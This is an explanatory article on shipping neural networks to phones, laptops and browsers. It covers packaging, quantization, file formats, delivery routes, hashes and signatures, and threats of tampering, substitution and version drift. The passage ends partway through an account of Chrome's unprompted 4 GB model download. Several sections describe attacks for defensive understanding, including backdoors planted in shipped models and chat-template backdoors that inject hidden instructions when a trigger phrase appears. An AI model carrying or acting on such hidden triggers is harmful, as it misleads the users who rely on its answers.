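# Sending trained neural networks to users' devices: packaging, delivery, local inference and the integrity of updates

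## What is installed on a device, and three ways it can be wrong

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that training has set, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote down. Most people meet such networks through a company's servers: the question travels to the server and the answer travels back. On-device inference works differently. The company still trains the network centrally, but then sends it to phones, laptops and browsers as a file, and each device calculates its own answers. (Inference is the field's word for using a trained network, as opposed to training it.)

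In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) found 320 model files on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, for tasks including speech, search ranking, power management and text message filtering. Apple, not the phone's owner, installs and updates these models. They run in the background, so the owner is unlikely to notice if the wrong one is running.

### The parts of a model package

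Since May 2025, Chrome on Android phones has had a filter that checks the notifications websites send and warns users about scams. *Fighting Unwanted Notifications with Machine Learning in Chrome* (Buonomo and Criel, 2025) explains how Google built it. The steps would be much the same on a laptop.

The publisher first gathers a large number of messages and marks each one as scam or harmless. Because real notifications are private, Google used its Gemini language model to write synthetic ones. The Chrome security team then checked this training data against real notifications that it had collected by subscribing to a variety of websites and that human experts had classified. Training goes through the examples repeatedly, each time slightly adjusting the network's numbers, called weights, to move the output towards the right label. In the simplest kind of layer, the network multiplies a list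 of numbers x by a table of weights W, adds a list of weights b and applies a fixed function f, which gives y = f(Wx + b). The output of one layer becomes the input of the next.

The weights are only a long list of numbers, so the laptop also needs the computation graph, which sets out the operations and their order. It needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number, because the network calculates only with numbers. It also needs settings, such as the longest message the filter accepts and the score above which a message counts as a scam. Some publishers add an adapter, a small extra set of weights that specializes one particular base model. Together, these parts and the weights make up the model package.

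Publishers often ship the package as one file. Google's *LiteRT-LM File Builder* puts the network, tokenizer, weights and metadata in a single container. The GGUF format from ggml, a library for running models, is designed to hold everything needed to load a model.

The runtime is the program on the laptop that opens the package and carries out the calculations. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on mobile AI, treats it as a separate layer that loads the package, prepares memory and sends each operation to the main processor, the graphics chip or a dedicated AI chip.

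Suppose a message now arrives: "Your parcel is waiting, pay the customs fee today." The tokenizer turns it into perhaps a dozen numbers. The runtime puts these through the graph and ends with a score, say 0.93. If the settings place the threshold at 0.8, the browser hides the message behind a warning. (Chrome on Android names the website that sent it and lets the user unsubscribe or look at it anyway.)

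Every part of the package contributed to that warning. With a different tokenizer, the same weights would multiply the wrong numbers. With the threshold at 0.95, the message would go through even with the same weights. The code around the package also affects the result. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes an experiment in which attackers altered the code that prepares images for the models but not the models themselves. The attack worked on about 82 percent of 320 apps and required no knowledge of the models.

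### Why publishers run models locally, and what they give up

Buonomo and Criel chose their design for privacy, since notifications are end-to-end encrypted and Google never receives their contents. Google's *Built-in AI*, a guide for web developers, adds speed as a reason, because local computation avoids a round trip to a server. Offline use and cost are also reasons. Google (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, notes that a developer pays no cloud inference cost when the user's own machine does the computing.

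There was a further reason to run scam detection on the device. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) reports that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, often too briefly for Google's crawlers to find it. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page, whereas a model on the laptop examines the page the user sees. In this design, suspicious behaviour by a page triggered Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for devices, which extracted signals such as the page's apparent purpose. Google's Safe Browsing servers then gave the final verdict.

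By October 2026, Google had moved the check to a model on its servers for users of Enhanced Protection, an optional stricter mode, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*. Page text now leaves the laptop, but only when a site shows strong signs of a scam. Google also announced changes to its Messages app that month. Droid Life's *Google Messages Update* (2026) lists an optional cloud check for phones as old as the Pixel 6, and a local check of unfamiliar links for only the Pixel 10 and later. Publishers thus decide feature by feature whether a model runs locally, and may reverse that decision.

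In exchange for these advantages, the publisher gives up control. When a model is on a user's laptop, instead of being a single copy on the publisher's own server, the user, or a program with enough rights, can copy, study and change it. Huang and colleagues argue that protection must then cover every form the model takes on the device, from the stored file to the version in memory. The user also gives up at least some disk space. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Chrome's local models take about 4 GB.

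It is also harder for a publisher to find a model's mistakes when the model runs on users' devices than when it runs on a server, where the operator can look at the requests. If notifications never reach Google, its engineers won't see the ones the filter misjudges unless users complain or the engineers collect examples themselves.

The installed version of a model can vary by device. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome tests a machine's graphics performance to choose between variants of Gemini Nano with about four billion and two billion weights. Some files also stay the same across operating system versions. Agyemang and colleagues took six message-filter files from an iPhone X running iOS 16.7 and found that four were byte-for-byte identical to files on the iOS 26.1 device.

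### Tampering, substitution and version drift

Suppose the browser's publisher has released version 5 of the scam filter and believes the laptop runs it. That belief can be wrong in three ways.

Tampering means changing a model's files or memory after publication. The laptop received the genuine version 5, but somebody later altered some of its weights, its threshold or its graph. The crudest change would make the filter pass everything, which a user might notice. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, is harder to spot. A filter with a backdoor could catch ordinary scams as well as before but let through any message that contains a particular phrase. An attacker does not need the training data to add one. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites an attack called DeepPayload, which planted backdoors in models that developers had already compiled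 and shipped.

Substitution means delivering a different model under the expected name or through the expected channel. Version 5 itself is unaltered, but the laptop received another package instead, which loads and runs normally. Labels inside the file do little to reveal the substitution, because whoever builds a GGUF or LiteRT-LM package types in its name, author and version.

Both of these require an adversary who alters or replaces the file, but version drift does not. It occurs when devices, or parts of one system, run different versions that people assume are the same. For example, the publisher releases version 5 on Monday, and the user's phone downloads it overnight. The user's laptop stays closed until Thursday and still has version 4, so the same message triggers a warning on one device but not the other. Drift can also occur within a single laptop if a new adapter is installed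 alongside an old base model.

Publishers often intend devices to differ, so a difference alone is not drift. Agyemang and colleagues found a model called PlanResolutionModel at version 9.2.0 on Apple TV and at 9.0.0, with lower-precision weights, on Apple's other systems. Differences cause problems when someone relies on the devices behaving alike, and they can be hard to detect. A website that uses Chrome's built-in model cannot query the model's version from JavaScript, although a person can look it up on an internal page of the browser. The GGUF naming convention treats a file with no version number in its name as version 1.0, so two different unlabelled files would both appear to be the first release. Ordinary delays are enough to cause drift, but an attacker may also exploit it, for example by keeping a laptop on an old version with a known weakness.

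### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing any bit gives, for all practical purposes, a different one. Agyemang and colleagues used SHA-256 to show that all 22 models of one file type in iPadOS 26.0.1 were identical to their counterparts in iOS 26.0. A mismatch does not show that the difference matters. Three of the Apple TV models they examined had the same weight files as the copies on other systems and differed only in an internal build label, which is enough to change a hash of the whole package.

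The laptop can compute the hash of the file it holds, but it needs a trustworthy hash to compare it with. If the publisher's download server supplies both the file and the hash, an attacker who controls the server can replace both. A digital signature addresses this. The publisher keeps a private key secret and builds the matching public key into the browser. It uses the private key to sign the hash of version 5. The browser can check the signature with the public key, but the public key cannot be used to create signatures. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key approved that hash. Schemes differ in which files the signature covers.

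Comparing the file on the laptop with the signed hash of version 5 would expose an altered or foreign file. It would miss a change made in memory after loading, because the file on disk stays the same. Drift can pass a signature check because version 4 also has a valid signature. To detect drift, the browser has to know that it should be running version 5.

### Integrity, quality and secrecy

An integrity check can confirm that a laptop holds the intended model, but not that the model is any good, which is a question of quality. Agyemang and colleagues wrote ten phishing messages and gave them to Apple's own message filters, whose models were unaltered and would have passed any integrity check. The filters labelled eight or nine of the ten as "transactional", the category for things like receipts and bank notices. The test was small, and it measured the label, not where the message would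 have appeared on the phone. In a separate test, changes to the text that a human reader would not see altered the label of 13 out of 20 messages in the Indian-English filter. This is also a quality problem, because the sender exploits the model's weaknesses without changing the package.

Secrecy is a separate issue. Many publishers want to hide their weights from competitors, and much of the research on local models concerns theft. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's systems, and in 368 of them, anyone who could reach the files could read the weights. That is not evidence that anybody had changed them. Secrecy affects integrity only in that readable weights make it easier to plan a change.

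### Who could cause harm

Attackers differ mainly in what they can reach.

| Who | Access needed | What they could do to the scam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inside the publisher | Training data, build system or signing key | Train a backdoor into the genuine version 5, or sign the wrong package |
| Someone on the delivery route | The download server, or the network between it and the laptop | Send another package, or an old one, in place of version 5 |
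| A malicious uploader | An account on a site where anyone can publish models | Offer a doctored filter under a familiar-looking name |
| Malware with full control of the device | Administrator rights on the laptop | Change the package on disk or in memory, or disable the code that checks it |
| The device's owner | The laptop itself | The same as the malware, with no need to break in |

The insider does not fit neatly into the definitions above. A backdoor introduced during training is already part of the model when the publisher releases it, so nobody has tampered with or substituted anything, and the hash and signature are both correct. The uploader threatens the scam filter only if the browser's publisher, or a user who installs models by hand, takes a model from a public collection.

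Research covers some of these people more than others. Agyemang and colleagues considered an ordinary app, a program with administrator rights, someone who has broken the phone's start-up protections, and a stranger who sends messages or media. They assumed that Apple's firmware and signed downloads were authentic, and excluded insiders and the interception of downloads. Their results therefore apply to the device but hardly at all to the delivery route.

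Huang and colleagues regard attacks on the model file as often more practical than attacks that require control of a user's input, because anyone can install an app on their own phone and take its model apart. They also stress that access to a model is not enough to make an attack work in practice. An altered filter on the attacker's own laptop harms nobody else until the attacker gets it onto other people's machines.

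The owner seems the least worrying entry in the table unless other people depend on the local model's output. Someone who disables their own scam filter mostly harms themselves. But in the design that Bawa and colleagues described in 2025, the laptop's model sent signals to Safe Browsing, and Google added the dangerous sites it discovered this way to blocklists that also protected other users. An owner with an altered model could have sent false signals, although Safe Browsing weighed them against other information about the site.

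## Packaging: from a trained model to a file a device can load

Training produces a checkpoint, a file of weights saved by the training framework, usually PyTorch. The network's structure is defined separately, in the Python training code. Phones do not normally run PyTorch or Python, so the publisher has to turn the checkpoint and the code into a package that a small runtime can load. Most toolchains export the graph, convert its operations, quantize the weights, attach a tokenizer and settings, and compile the result for particular chips, though the details and sometimes the order differ.

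Apple showed developers the whole sequence in June 2026, when it announced Core AI. Core AI succeeds Apple's Core ML framework, according to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI*.

### Exporting the graph and converting its operations

Apple's developer talk *Dive into Core AI model authoring and optimization* (2026) starts with a toy network of two layers. The first layer turns 256 numbers into 512, and the second turns those into 10. PyTorch's export function takes the network and one example input, and returns the operations in order, the weights, and the shape of every array that passes between operations. The later steps don't need the original Python code.

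Exporting a model can lock settings that were flexible during training. According to Ultralytics' *Apple Core AI Export*, which documents conversions of the company's own YOLO object detectors, a detector exported for images 640 pixels wide always runs at that size, and the software ignores a request for 320 or 1,280.

A converter then goes through the exported graph node by node and replaces each PyTorch operation with one the target runtime has, as Apple's *Core AI PyTorch Extensions (coreai-torch)* explains. Where the runtime has no direct equivalent, the converter has to build one from other operations, which can be slow. Core AI has no operation for picking the few highest scores in a list, so the last step of the YOLO detector became a full sort. On an iPhone 17 Pro, the model took 3.01 milliseconds with that step in the graph and 1.28 milliseconds without it, although the app then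 had to select the detections itself. Some models do not convert at all. Engineers can also write their own code for the graphics chip, which Apple's converter embeds in the package.

Conversion alone should barely change a model's outputs. Ultralytics ran its converted models on one image for each of seven tasks and compared the outputs with those of the same models in another format. At full 32-bit precision, no output value differed by more than 0.0068. One image per task is enough to catch a broken conversion, but it provides little evidence about how the models handle rare inputs.

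### How large the file is

The weights take up most of the package, and their size follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A language model with 3 billion weights therefore takes 6 GB at 16 bits per weight, 1.5 GB at 4 bits and 0.75 GB at 2 bits. Apple's talk also used SAM 3, a model with 850 million weights that outlines whatever object the user names in a photo. The formula gives 3.4 GB at 32 bits and 425 MB at 4 bits, and the engineers' files were over 3 GB and about 430 MB.

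In a second talk, Apple's *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI*, a developer builds a vocabulary app in which students photograph an object and get a flashcard for it. The SAM 3 package is 623 MB, or nearly 6 bits per weight on average. Together with a language model of 600 million weights, it adds over 1 GB to the app's download, even for people who will never use the feature. The developer decides to deliver the models separately, and only to users who ask for them.

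### Quantization, worked by hand

Quantization makes the file smaller by storing each weight less precisely. The simplest method takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value and divides the range into equal steps. Four bits can represent 16 numbers, and a symmetric scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7.

For the weights 0.82, −0.31, 0.05 and −1.27, the largest absolute value is 1.27, so the step, or scale, is 1.27 ÷ 7, about 0.181. The converter divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number. The file stores these whole numbers and one copy of the scale. To use a weight, the device multiplies its stored number by the scale.

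| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored as | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 4.52 | 5 | 0.907 | +0.087 |
| −0.31 | −1.71 | −2 | −0.363 | −0.053 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | −0.050 |
| −1.27 | −7.00 | −7 | −1.270 | 0 |

Each error is at most half a step, about 0.091, but the effect on the output depends on the input. Suppose a layer multiplies these weights by four inputs and adds up the results. For the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 1, the original weights give −0.71 and the recovered ones −0.73, because the errors mostly cancel. For the inputs 1, −1, −1 and 1, the original weights give −0.19 and the recovered ones exactly 0, because the errors add up. A real network has millions of such sums, and for most inputs the error falls between these two cases.

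One unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for its whole group, so small groups help. The 4-bit preset that Apple's engineers used on SAM 3 gives each channel (a slice of the weight table) its own scale. For iPhones, they used palettization instead, in which each stored number points to an entry in a short table of values.

### Why the quantized model needs its own tests

Apple's engineers used SAM 3 to outline all the flowers in a photo. The 32-bit version found every flower, but the 4-bit version missed one that was partly hidden.

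To find the cause, the engineers ran the original and compressed models on the same input and measured how similar the results of each operation were. Most of the worst mismatches came from the detector, the part that produces the final outlines. It holds only 4 percent of the weights, so compressing it had saved little space. It takes about 68 MB at 16 bits and 17 MB at 4 bits. The engineers left the detector uncompressed, and the missing flower reappeared in the output.

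This demonstration used one photo, and the engineers knew which answer to expect. But it shows why test results for the original model do not automatically apply to the quantized file, which has different weights and can give different answers, sometimes only on harder cases. Quantization can also change a model's security properties. For example, the attacks that Huang and colleagues survey include a backdoor that exploits it.

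The packaged model may differ from the trained one in other ways. For the iPhone version of SAM 3, engineers rewrote parts of the network to suit the chip and reduced the input image from 1,008 to 336 pixels. Publishers therefore need to test the package they ship, ideally on the devices that will run it.

### Training the model to tolerate rounding

At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, and rounding a finished model does much more damage. If the four values are spaced evenly around zero and the largest is again 1.27, they are −1.27, −0.42, 0.42 and 1.27. The weights 0.82 and 0.05 both become 0.42, although the first was about sixteen times as large.

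Quantization-aware training addresses this by making the network work with rounded weights while training can still change them. Apple (2025), in a technical report on its language models, describes how it did this for its on-device model of about 3 billion weights. During training, the network replaces its weights W with

W̃ = s · (clamp(round(W/s + z), q_min, q_max) − z)

Here, s is the scale and z is an offset that sets which stored number stands for zero. The clamp function replaces any number outside the range from q_min to q_max with the nearest limit. With s = 0.181, z = 0 and a range from −7 to 7, the formula gives the 4-bit results in the table.

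The network thus makes its predictions with rounded weights, but training uses the resulting errors to adjust the precise weights. A tiny change to a precise weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the usual calculation gives no direction in which to adjust it. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, leaves the rounding out of this calculation.

Apple also learned the scale during training, through a factor f in s = f · max(|W|) / q_max. A smaller f clips the few largest weights but gives the others finer steps. The engineers found that training ran more smoothly when the four values were −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the scale than when they were −2, −1, 0 and 1. They kept the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, at 4 bits.

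### Adapters fit one base model

Apple then recovered some of the lost quality with adapters trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base weights and trains a small correction alongside them. If a layer normally calculates f(Wx + b), the adapted layer calculates f(Wx + BAx + b), where A and B are two narrow tables of weights. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, W has about 4.2 million weights. If A and B have a width of 16, they have 65,536 weights between them, or about 1.6 percent as many. A publisher can therefore send one large base model and a small adapter for each task. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, works this way.

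The correction is only valid for the weights it was trained with. In the 4-bit example, the weight 0.82 came back as 0.907, so an adapter that repaired the error would add −0.087. Adding the same adapter to a more precise copy of the model, where the weight is still 0.82, gives 0.733, an error as large as the one the adapter was meant to repair. Retraining the base model causes the same problem on a larger scale, since many of its weights may have changed.

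A runtime may not detect the mismatch. If the tables have the right dimensions, the multiplication still works and the model produces a worse answer. Publishers therefore need to record exactly which base model each adapter belongs to, including its quantization, and retrain the adapters when the base changes. Apple's 2025 framework also let outside developers train adapters for its model, but the company has since withdrawn that option.

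### Tokenizer, settings and compilation

The converted network still needs the parts that connect it to text or images. For language models, Apple's *coreai-models*, a collection of export recipes, produces a folder containing one or more model files and the tokenizer. Image models need less, but they still need some settings. When Ultralytics deleted the metadata file from one of its packages, the detector still loaded, but without the category names it labelled objects "class0", "class1" and so on.

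The last step is to compile the model for the chips it will run on. A publisher can leave this to the device, which compiles the model when it first loads it. For a large model that can mean a long wait, so Apple's tools can do part of the work in advance on the developer's computer. The result suits only one family of chips. In the vocabulary app, the developer made a separate download for each chip family and added code that requests the right one. A single release of the model then consists of several files, each with its own hash.

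Compilation can also introduce errors. In a post on the Apple Developer Forums' *Core AI* page in autumn 2026, a team that had moved an image generator to the new framework reported that some operations gave wrong results when compiled in advance, with no error message. One combination of operations returned output unrelated to the correct answer on all three chips tested, and another failed on some chips but worked on others. The same package gave correct results when the device compiled it. This is one team's report, but the team filed a small test case with Apple for each fault.

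### Can opening the file run code?

Model formats differ in what they allow a file to contain. For security, the most important difference is whether opening a malicious file can run arbitrary code.

| Format | What it holds | Can opening it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Python pickle | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | Yes, by design |
| safetensors | Weights and a short description of them | No |
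| GGUF | Weights, tokenizer, settings and often a chat template | Not by design, but the template runs each time someone uses the model |
| ONNX | Graph and weights | Not by design, though some operations are open to abuse |
| LiteRT (.tflite) | Graph and weights, sometimes with labels or a vocabulary | Not by design |
| ExecuTorch (.pte) | A list of operations, with weights and other data | Not by design |
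| Core AI (.aimodel) | Graph and weights, a hash and metadata | Not by design, but it can include code for the graphics chip |
| Executable with built-in weights | The model and its runtime in one program | Yes, because it is a program |

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and PyTorch adopted it early. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file is a small program. Python rebuilds the saved object by carrying out the file's instructions, which can call almost any function available on the computer. In March 2025 the researchers looked at the 16,661 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9 percent still contained pickle files.

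PyTorch now opens these files by default with a restricted loader, which permits only a short list of functions. This blocks the obvious attacks, but also some harmless models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4 percent had at least one model that the loader would refuse. Kellas and colleagues note that some libraries respond by turning the protection off. Their tool works out from a library's source code which functions its models need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

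Pickle files are mainly a risk when an engineer downloads a public checkpoint and loads it for conversion, since phones rarely open them. Malicious code in the file could run on the engineer's computer and alter the package before anyone has hashed or signed it.

Hugging Face created safetensors to remove this risk. *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes the file as a header of at most 100 MB, which lists the tables of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The file contains nothing to execute. It also has no graph, so the program that opens it must already know the network's structure.

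For unusual networks, that knowledge often comes as Python code in the same repository, which brings the risk back. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 percent. The code runs with the user's full rights if the user sets an option to trust it. One automated scanner found weaknesses in 7.7 percent of these repositories, though most were minor. A safe weight format therefore protects users only if they also check the code that comes with it.

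Formats made for devices mostly avoid code by naming operations that the runtime already knows. ONNX is an open standard for moving models between frameworks. Kellas and colleagues mention that people could abuse some of its operations in particular settings, but knew of no real attacks. LiteRT is Google's runtime for mobile devices, and ExecuTorch is PyTorch's. PyTorch's *pte file format* describes an ExecuTorch file as a structured list of program data, optionally followed by segments of further data.

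Core AI packages follow the same pattern, except that a developer can include code for the graphics chip. This code runs when an app uses the model. Code on a graphics chip cannot open files or network connections by itself, so the risk is much smaller than with pickle. The package also contains a file with a hash of the model program, but this file does little to protect it. Ultralytics removed it and the model loaded and gave the same predictions. (The test did not cover a hash that was present but wrong.)

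Some publishers instead ship a complete program. Mozilla's llamafile, for example, joins the weights to a copy of llama.cpp, a widely used runtime for language models. The user has only one file to download and start, but has to trust it like any other program from the internet, because there is no separate data file that a trusted runtime could open.

### Data that changes what the model does

A file that runs no code when opened can still control the model's behaviour through the weights, the threshold and the tokenizer. In a GGUF file, the chat template does so too. It combines the separate messages of a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that a language model reads, and adds the markers that the model learned in training. The template is a short program with conditions and loops, and the runtime executes it every time the model answers.

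Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested whether an attacker could put a backdoor in a model file's chat template. The attacker could publish a modified file on a public site, but had no access to the training data or the victim's computer and did not change any weights. The altered templates added hidden instructions when the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across 18 models and four runtimes, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent when the phrase was present, and the researchers measured no loss when it was absent. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the files. The study assumed that the victim had already downloaded a doctored file, so it does not show how often people would download one.

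Comparing only the weights with the originals would show a perfect match. A hash of the whole file would reveal the change, but many GGUF files may have no trustworthy hash to compare it with. Fogel and colleagues point out that the companies behind open models typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantized files that people run. The volunteer's file differs from the company's release in every quantized weight, so the company's hash can't be used to check it. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files.

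### Faults in the code that reads the file

Even a file of pure data has to pass through a parser, the part of the runtime that reads the file and loads its contents into memory. If the parser trusts a false size or a misleading file path, a malicious file can make it do things the format doesn't allow.

The code that loads several of these formats has had security faults. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software faults, describes how llama.cpp miscalculated a size when reading GGUF files, which let a file write data of the attacker's choosing beyond the memory set aside for the data. The developers had fixed a similar fault in the same code in 2025 but missed some places. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) records an ONNX fault that let a model read files outside its own folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54950* (2025) reports that loading a model in ExecuTorch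 could crash the runtime and possibly run an attacker's code. Even PyTorch's restricted pickle loader had a fault that could corrupt memory and might have let a file run code, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026).

Developers have fixed all four. Pickle differs in practice because running code is part of how the format works, so a fix has to restrict the format itself. Parsers have also begun to get closer attention. For Trail of Bits' *PyTorch ExecuTorch Code Review* (2026), three security consultants reviewed the runtime for a combined nine weeks in January and February 2026, concentrating on how it reads and loads model files. But a fix protects a device only once the new runtime is installed, and an app that includes its own copy of the runtime keeps the fault until its developer releases an update.

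## Delivery: how multi-gigabyte models reach devices

Downloading a model of several gigabytes takes up disk space and can use up a mobile data allowance, so someone has to decide whether it is worth it. Publishers use four main routes to deliver models to devices. These routes differ in who chooses the model, whose servers send it and how the device's owner can refuse.

| Route | Examples | Who decides | Who hosts the file | How the owner can refuse |
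|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Apple Intelligence, Windows AI components | Apple or Microsoft | Apple or Microsoft | Turn off the features or pause updates |
| System service or browser | Android's AICore, Chrome | Google, though an app or website can set off the download | Google | In Chrome, through a setting |
| App store | Google's AI packs, Apple's Background Assets | The app's developer | The store or, with Apple, the developer | Not install the app or, on Android, decline a large download over mobile data |
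| Public hub | Hugging Face, Ollama | The user | The hub | Not download the model |

### Models from the system, the store and the hub

Apple and Microsoft treat their own models as parts of the operating system. Apple Intelligence downloads its larger models separately from the system software, and turning it off on a Mac frees about 7 GB, according to *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model* (Cuevas, 2026). Windows Update delivers Phi Silica, Microsoft's small language model for PCs with a dedicated AI chip, as a component with its own version number. Microsoft makes a different package for each chip maker, much as the vocabulary app's developer made one for each family of Apple chips.

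Android has a system service called AICore, which downloads Gemini Nano and keeps it up to date for all the apps that use it. Google tells developers that this saves disk space, since apps that use the shared copy don't need their own model, but Google also decides when the model is updated. AICore has no direct internet access, so it sends its download requests through Private Compute Services, a separate app whose source code is public.

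Chrome also keeps one shared copy, but makes it available to websites as well as to its own features. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* gives the model's size as 4.27 GB. Once Chrome has installed the model, any site the user visits over a secure connection can run it, and the user sees no consent request or sign that it is running.

A developer who wants a particular model instead of the one the system supplies can send it with the app. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* describes how this works on Android. The developer puts the model in an "AI pack", which Google's store hosts at no extra charge. The pack can download with the app, right after installation, or when the app requests it. AI packs may contain only models, so program code must go in the app itself.

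In 2025 Google allowed up to 1.5 GB for each pack, measured after compression, and 4 GB for the whole app. The 623 MB image model in the vocabulary app would fit easily in one pack. A model as large as Chrome's would need three packs and use the app's entire 4 GB allowance.

The developer can also choose which phones receive a pack, based on phone model, chip or memory. For example, the store could send a model only to phones with at least 6 GB of memory. A phone that matches none of the developer's criteria gets an empty pack, so the app has to work without the model. If a download is larger than 200 MB and the phone is not on Wi-Fi, the store waits for the user's explicit consent to use mobile data. On Wi-Fi, it can download the same model without asking.

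Apple's Background Assets framework offers nearly the same three timings. Developers can host the files themselves or, since 2025, store up to 200 GB on Apple's servers.

Hugging Face and Ollama deliver only the models a user requests. Ollama is a program that fetches a model by name and runs it with a single command. The user has to judge whether a file is genuine, since anyone can upload to Hugging Face.

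### Chrome's download, step by step

Google's October 2025 guide to model management describes the whole sequence for Chrome. Suppose a user opens a news site with a button that summarizes articles, and their laptop does not yet have Gemini Nano.

Chrome downloads the model the first time any site calls one of the browser's built-in AI functions. If the user's browser profile is new and scam detection is active, a site can sometimes trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available.

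Chrome then tests the graphics chip to choose between the larger and smaller variants of the model. If a computer fails this test but meets separate requirements, Chrome runs the model on the main processor. If it meets neither set of requirements, Chrome downloads nothing.

The download runs in the background and continues if the user closes the tab. If the connection drops, Chrome continues from where it left off. If the user closes the browser, the download resumes at the next start if that is within 30 days. Some functions, such as proofreading, need an adapter as well as the base model. Chrome downloads that adapter at the same time but does not download adapters for other functions in advance.

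After the model is installed, Chrome checks for a new version whenever the browser starts and for new adapters every day. It can add a new adapter to the existing base model, but a new base model always needs new adapters.

Chrome keeps using the old model while the new one downloads, so the disk must temporarily hold both, which takes about 8 GB if each is 4 GB. Even so, Chrome does not repeat the free-space check it made before the first download.

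Chrome also deletes the model automatically when free disk space falls below a threshold, when an employer's policy disables the feature, or when the user has gone 30 days without meeting other criteria, which may include using the AI functions. The deletion can happen in the middle of a task, so a summary button that worked when the user opened the page may fail ten minutes later. Chrome does not download the model again until a site calls one of the functions. It removes the leftover adapters after a further 30 days.

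### What one download costs

The time a download takes follows from the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = size in gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ speed in megabits per second

A 4 GB model takes about 11 minutes to download at 50 megabits a second and about 53 minutes at 10 megabits a second. Most people would not notice either download in the background, unless they pay for data by the gigabyte.

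If 500 million computers each download one 4-gigabyte copy, the publisher's servers send 2 billion gigabytes, or 2 exabytes. Sending four new versions a year in full would take 8 exabytes.

### Whole files, differences and chunks

Software companies have long kept updates small by sending only the parts of a program that changed. Whether this works for a model depends on how many of its stored numbers change between versions and how widely the changes are scattered.

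Quantization can leave a stored number the same even when training changes the original weight. In the 4-bit example, where the scale was 0.181, the weight 0.82 became 5 and the weight 0.05 became 0. If further training moves these weights to 0.86 and 0.10 and the scale stays the same, the first still rounds to 5, but the second now rounds to 1. Light training may therefore leave many stored numbers unchanged, while training a new base model changes most of them.

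Chrome sends the whole file every time. Google says this is because the weights can be very different from one version to the next, and because calculating and applying the differences can be slow for such large files.

Google Play sends only the differences when it updates an app. This saves the most when the developer changes the app but not the model. A user with a 1 GB model then downloads a few megabytes of new code and keeps the AI pack that contains the model. If the developer has retrained the model, the saving is likely to be small. AI packs change only when the app is updated, so a developer has to release a new version of the app to correct the model.

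Hugging Face splits large files into chunks of about 64 KB and stores identical chunks only once. It chooses the boundaries by content, so inserting a few bytes near the start of a file does not change every later chunk. Correcting the chat template in a GGUF file, for example, leaves nearly all the chunks the same. This mainly reduces upload sizes and the hub's own storage. Users download less only if their download program has kept the earlier chunks.

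Reusing unchanged chunks helps very little when a model is retrained, even if few weights change. A 64 KB chunk holds about 131,000 weights at 4 bits each. If one weight in 10,000 changes, at random places, an average chunk contains 13 changes, and the probability that a given chunk has none is about e^(−13), or roughly one in 500,000. A 4 GB file has only about 61,000 chunks, so probably none could be reused.

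A list of the individual changes would be much smaller in this case. Only 800,000 of the file's 8 billion weights have changed, so at about 5 bytes for each position and new value, the list takes 4 MB. But if half the weights have changed, the list takes 20 GB, five times as much as the model itself. More efficient ways of writing the list exist, but they save little once most of the weights have changed.

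Ollama splits a model into larger pieces, storing the weights, the chat template and the settings separately. It identifies each piece by its hash and downloads only the pieces that differ. Updating the template takes a download of a few kilobytes, but any change to the weights means downloading all of them again.

*FM-Delta* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024) stores fine-tuned models (existing models trained further) as compressed differences from the original model, without losing any precision. The method cut storage by about half on average. This result is for closely related models stored on servers, which is a favourable case. At the same ratio, updating a 4 GB model would still take a 2 GB download, and the device would have to keep the old version and calculate the new one from it.

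Adapters are the more practical kind of partial update for now. A 100 MB adapter downloads in 16 seconds at 50 megabits a second, compared with 11 minutes for the 4 GB model, but the publisher still has to send everything again when the base model changes.

### The dispute over Chrome's unprompted download

According to Google's guide, a website's request triggers the model's download. In spring 2026, some users found the model on computers where nobody had used an AI feature.

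The argument became public in early May, when the computer scientist Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on the blog That Privacy Guy. On 23 April, Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated privacy audit. Software loaded one website after another and waited five minutes on each, without anyone typing or clicking. By 29 April the profile contained 4 GB of weights for Gemini Nano.

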